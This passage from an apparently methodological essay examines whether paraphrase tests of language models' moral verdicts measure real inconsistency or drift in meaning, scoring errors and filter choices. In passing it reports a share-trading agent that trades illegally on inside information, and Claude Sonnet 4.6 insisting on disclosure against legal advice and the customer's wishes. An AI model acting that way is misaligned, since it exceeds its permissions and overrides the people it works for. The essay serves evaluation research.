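The interpretation therefore depends on whether the paraphrases are equivalent. Libert and colleagues state that they paraphrased each scenario fully while "holding every morally relevant feature and every numerical value constant", but they report no check by raters or software. The meaning could easily drift, because these scenarios depend on how firmly an instruction forbids something and how strong the evidence is. In the fintech scenario, for example, the instructions permit the agent to disclose the details but discourage it unless necessary. If one paraphrase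 asked the agent to "prefer" the link and another told it to "use" the link, an obedient agent would have good reason to respond to them differently.

A second experiment by Libert and colleagues provides better evidence that the models are inconsistent, because some of its edits were very narrow. They took an older scenario in which a share-trading agent can act illegally on inside information, and varied features such as the company's name, the manager's name, the names of the software tools and the wording. Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 0% of runs with certain company names and in up to 88.7% of runs on other variants. All nine types of variation had a significant effect on its behaviour. A company's name could hardly make insider trading more acceptable, so drift in meaning is unlikely to explain the effect of the names.

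However, across the four models that ever broke the rule, rewording had a much larger average effect than changing names. Libert and colleagues suggest that effects grow with the number of changed words. But changing more words also creates more chances to change a fact, so accidental changes in meaning would produce the same pattern. The experiment shows that some models react to morally irrelevant details, but it doesn't show that wording alone produced the 99 points in the main study.

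Drift also affects decisiveness, another part of their combined score. Decisiveness is meant to penalise agents that choose almost at random, but they calculate it from the average rate of acting across the five paraphrases. An agent that always acts on three paraphrases and never on the other two averages 60% and scores 0.04 out of 1, even though it makes the same choice every time it sees a given paraphrase. In the fintech scenario, six models scored below 0.20, and Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt produced opposite choices about half the time. The averages alone can't support that conclusion, because consistent but opposite answers to different paraphrases would give the same score.

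### Changing the stakes as well as the wording

A model that never changes its answer passes any paraphrase test, so a test that also raises the stakes is more informative. In the upsell scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, so its answers clearly depended on something relevant. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large recommended it about equally often at every price.

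The levels of stakes also help in judging whether drift could plausibly explain a paraphrase's effect. Suppose moving up one level changes an agent's rate by five points, but a paraphrase at the same level changes it by 60. A slight accidental change in the stakes is then unlikely to be the cause, although a change in another feature, such as what the instructions permit, could be. If moving up one level changes the rate by 50 points, even a small drift in the stakes might explain the effect.

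Libert and colleagues summarise the response to stakes in a monotonicity score, which compares the net change from the lowest to the highest level with the total movement up and down. If the rates are 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 50%, the net change is 40 points and the total movement is 100, so the score is about 0.4. An agent with a constant rate never reverses direction, so it scores a perfect 1. This is sensible, since someone may hold that an agent should always wait for approval, however high the stakes. But it means the score doesn't detect an agent that ignores the situation.

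Another part of the design does detect it. Libert and colleagues added versions in which everyone affected wants the same action and the relevant authority permits it. The agent should act in half of these and not in the other half. An agent that always waits gets half of them right, which is no better than chance, and its combined score for the scenario falls to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly on these versions of the fintech scenario. It insisted on disclosing the details even after the legal team warned it that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online instead.

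Training can also make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small model for good moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy at finding the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often.

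### Flips that the scoring creates

A scorer that misreads replies can produce flips even if the model never changes its verdict. Suppose a model always approves of Mara's act, but the scorer misreads 5% of its replies at random. The flip rate is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, by the same formula as for rerun disagreement. If one paraphrase leads the model to answer "acceptable" and the scorer recognises only "permissible", the error becomes systematic, and repeated runs won't average it out.

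*Flaw or Artifact?* gives an extreme example from a multiple-choice science test. The usual scoring method compared the probabilities that Gemma-2, a small open model, assigned to the answer options, rather than evaluating its replies. By this method, the model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the replies were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

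The paper concludes that the sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but its own human check suggests a more modest conclusion. Annotators scored the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48%. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as long as roughly as many become right as become wrong. Moral verdicts can change in the same way, so an unchanged share of "permissible" answers doesn't show that a model is consistent.

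These templates varied the instructions and the answer format, not the questions, so changes in a story's meaning played no part. For a moral paraphrase set, the researcher can have people read the replies behind a sample of flips and an equal number of non-flips. She should also do this if a program searches the replies for a particular action, as Libert and colleagues' program did, because a pattern that fits replies to one paraphrase might miss the same action in replies to another.

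### Stricter filters

The most direct way to reduce drift is to filter paraphrases more strictly. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested how much this changes the results on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and then judged whether each asked for exactly the same information as the original. The paraphrases also had to pass a two-way entailment test. Five annotators checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed with the automated checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

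The lowest agreement, 92.4%, was on school-level mathematics problems, which had about eight paraphrases each. If every disagreement marks a faulty paraphrase and the faults are spread at random, about half of the problems had at least one. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results within 15% of the paraphrase sets for these problems, so faulty paraphrases could in principle account for all of the conflicts. A measure that counts any conflict within a set is especially vulnerable to drift in meaning, because one faulty paraphrase can make the whole set count as inconsistent.

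The researchers then repeated the analysis on this benchmark with a second judge, keeping only paraphrases that both judges accepted. The table shows how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across the set:

| Model | One judge | With GPT-5.4-mini as second judge | With GPT-5 as second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
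| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Paraphrases per problem | 8.4 | 4.4 | 7.3 |

The paper's conclusion that its findings don't depend on how strict the filter is holds for the weak models. But with GPT-5 as the second judge, the flip rate fell by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by half for GPT-4.1-mini. This fits the mixture formula, in which a fixed number of faulty texts accounts for a larger share of a consistent model's flips. GPT-5.4-mini rejected far more paraphrases than GPT-5 did, yet the flip rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini fell less, so the number of paraphrases a filter removes is a poor measure of how well it works.

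The researchers also describe their results as conservative lower bounds, because real users vary their wording more than the filtered paraphrases do. That would be true if every remaining paraphrase were valid. But any that still change a dilemma's meaning can raise the measured rates, so the rates might be too high or too low.

### How strict filters can hide real inconsistency

A filter can also make a model look more consistent than it is, because light edits pass more easily than bold rewrites. In a hypothetical set of 100 valid paraphrases, a model flips on 2% of the 50 light edits and 20% of the 50 bold rewrites, so its true flip rate is 11%. If the filter accepts 90% of the light edits but only 30% of the bold rewrites, 45 light edits and 15 bold rewrites remain. The expected flip rate then falls to 6.5%, even though none of the paraphrases the filter removed had drifted in meaning.

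*Same Question, Different Answers* guards against near-copies by rejecting any paraphrase that shares 80% or more of its words with the original. For Mara's case, a paraphrase of the same length would have to replace at least eight of the 38 words. This minimum is useful, but it excludes rewrites that only reorder the clauses, and such reordering may well affect a model. The filter also doesn't show how the rejected paraphrases differ from the accepted ones. A researcher can find out by recording how much each group was reworded and having people check some of the rejected texts.

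People can also write and check all the paraphrases themselves. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) did this for 1,000 everyday reasoning problems in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* Their dataset, ParaNLU, contains 7,782 paraphrases written by paid online workers. One of the three researchers checked every paraphrase in its context. A second researcher and two outside annotators rechecked 100 of them, and agreement among all four people was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

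To measure consistency, Srikanth and colleagues calculated the share θ of a problem's paraphrases that a model answers correctly. The probability that two phrasings give the same result is then

1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E is the average over all problems. This is the rerun formula with different texts in place of repeated runs. The best of their models for accuracy, a version of RoBERTa, scored about 0.9, so one pair of phrasings in ten gave one right and one wrong answer. RoBERTa is old, but as a classifier it gives the same output whenever it reads the same text, so chance plays no part in this figure.

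Srikanth and colleagues considered checking the paraphrases with entailment models but found the models too strict. They also had two language models write 7,295 paraphrases and validated these by hand in the same way. In three of the four parts of the dataset, RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases than on the human ones. The automatic ones stayed closer to the original wording and were slightly more likely to pass a two-way entailment test. This suggests that a set made and filtered by software would have overstated RoBERTa's consistency.

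The evidence is inconclusive because human writers were allowed to add small details. Srikanth and colleagues accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", as long as the problem's correct answer stays the same. Some of the extra flips could therefore come from changed content rather than bolder wording. The exception among the four parts is also the closest to moral judgment, since it builds on a collection of everyday social norms.

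Their standard of validity doesn't transfer directly to moral dilemmas either, because it relies on an answer key and because details like the coupon could matter morally. Whoever validates paraphrases of moral dilemmas would have to use a feature list instead.

### Comparing the model with people and with other edits

When checking every pair by hand is too expensive, the researcher can collect human verdicts only on the pairs where the model changed its verdict. If people judge Mara the same way in both versions, the evidence that the model is inconsistent is stronger, though not conclusive. If people's verdicts shift in the same direction as the model's, the paraphrase may have changed the dilemma's meaning, or people and the model may share a framing effect.

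Equivalence ratings can help in the same way if she compares them with the flips pair by pair. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) paraphrased the instructions for models that grade answers, and found low agreement between the grades under different versions. Three annotators rated how far each pair of instructions required the same task, and their ratings averaged 76 out of 100. The paper interprets this as high equivalence, but some pairs could still be doubtful. Drift would be a likely cause if most disagreements came from the low-rated pairs, but not if they were just as common among pairs rated near 100.

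A comparison between people and models also needs a control for ordinary sensitivity to wording. MedPerturb, a benchmark of clinical cases, reported that changes to a patient's gender or to the style of the text influenced models more than they influenced medical experts. Yang and colleagues reanalysed its data using plain paraphrases as the control, written by a model to change about as many words as the edits under study. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, when about six would be expected by chance at a 5% threshold. In a separate test on 919 medical questions, changing the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%.

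The same control would make van Nuenen and Sachdeva's result easier to interpret. Their viewpoint rewrites flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than their surface edits did, but a third-person retelling usually changes many more words, so part of the gap could come from the amount of rewriting. A control paraphrase would keep the viewpoint and change as many words as the retelling does. It would need its own check for drift in meaning, because faulty controls would flip more verdicts and make the effect of viewpoint look too small.

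### Whether all models move the same way

The easiest check is to compare how several models respond to the same paraphrase, which requires no extra texts or people. If a paraphrase accidentally weakens the case for turning the valve, all models that read it accurately should become less likely to approve. If only one model changes its verdict, or if some become more approving and others less, a change in the paraphrase's meaning is a less likely explanation.

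The direction of verdict changes is also informative in large datasets. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits changed verdicts about equally often in each direction, as expected by chance. When they added a remark that other people blamed the narrator, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. The models were responding to new information in the remark. If supposedly harmless paraphrases produced a similar shift, they would be worth rechecking. But changes can balance overall even when individual paraphrases have drifted in meaning.

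Models' verdicts can also shift together when a paraphrase has kept its meaning, because the models may share reactions to particular words. If every model's verdict becomes harsher when "turns the valve" is changed to "operates the valve", the likely cause is a shared bias. And if a paraphrase has a subtle fault, the best model may be the only one to detect it, and so appear inconsistent. The check is therefore more useful for choosing which texts to reread than for deciding whether they are valid.

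Libert and colleagues' design is well suited to telling faulty paraphrases from an inconsistent model, since nine models responded to the same five paraphrases of each scenario. If one fintech paraphrase made nearly all of them more willing to disclose the details, that paraphrase would be the first to check against the others. If a different paraphrase was the outlier for each model, the large spreads would be much stronger evidence that the models are inconsistent. The published spreads and averages don't show which of these happened, but the code is public, so other researchers could rerun the experiment to find out.
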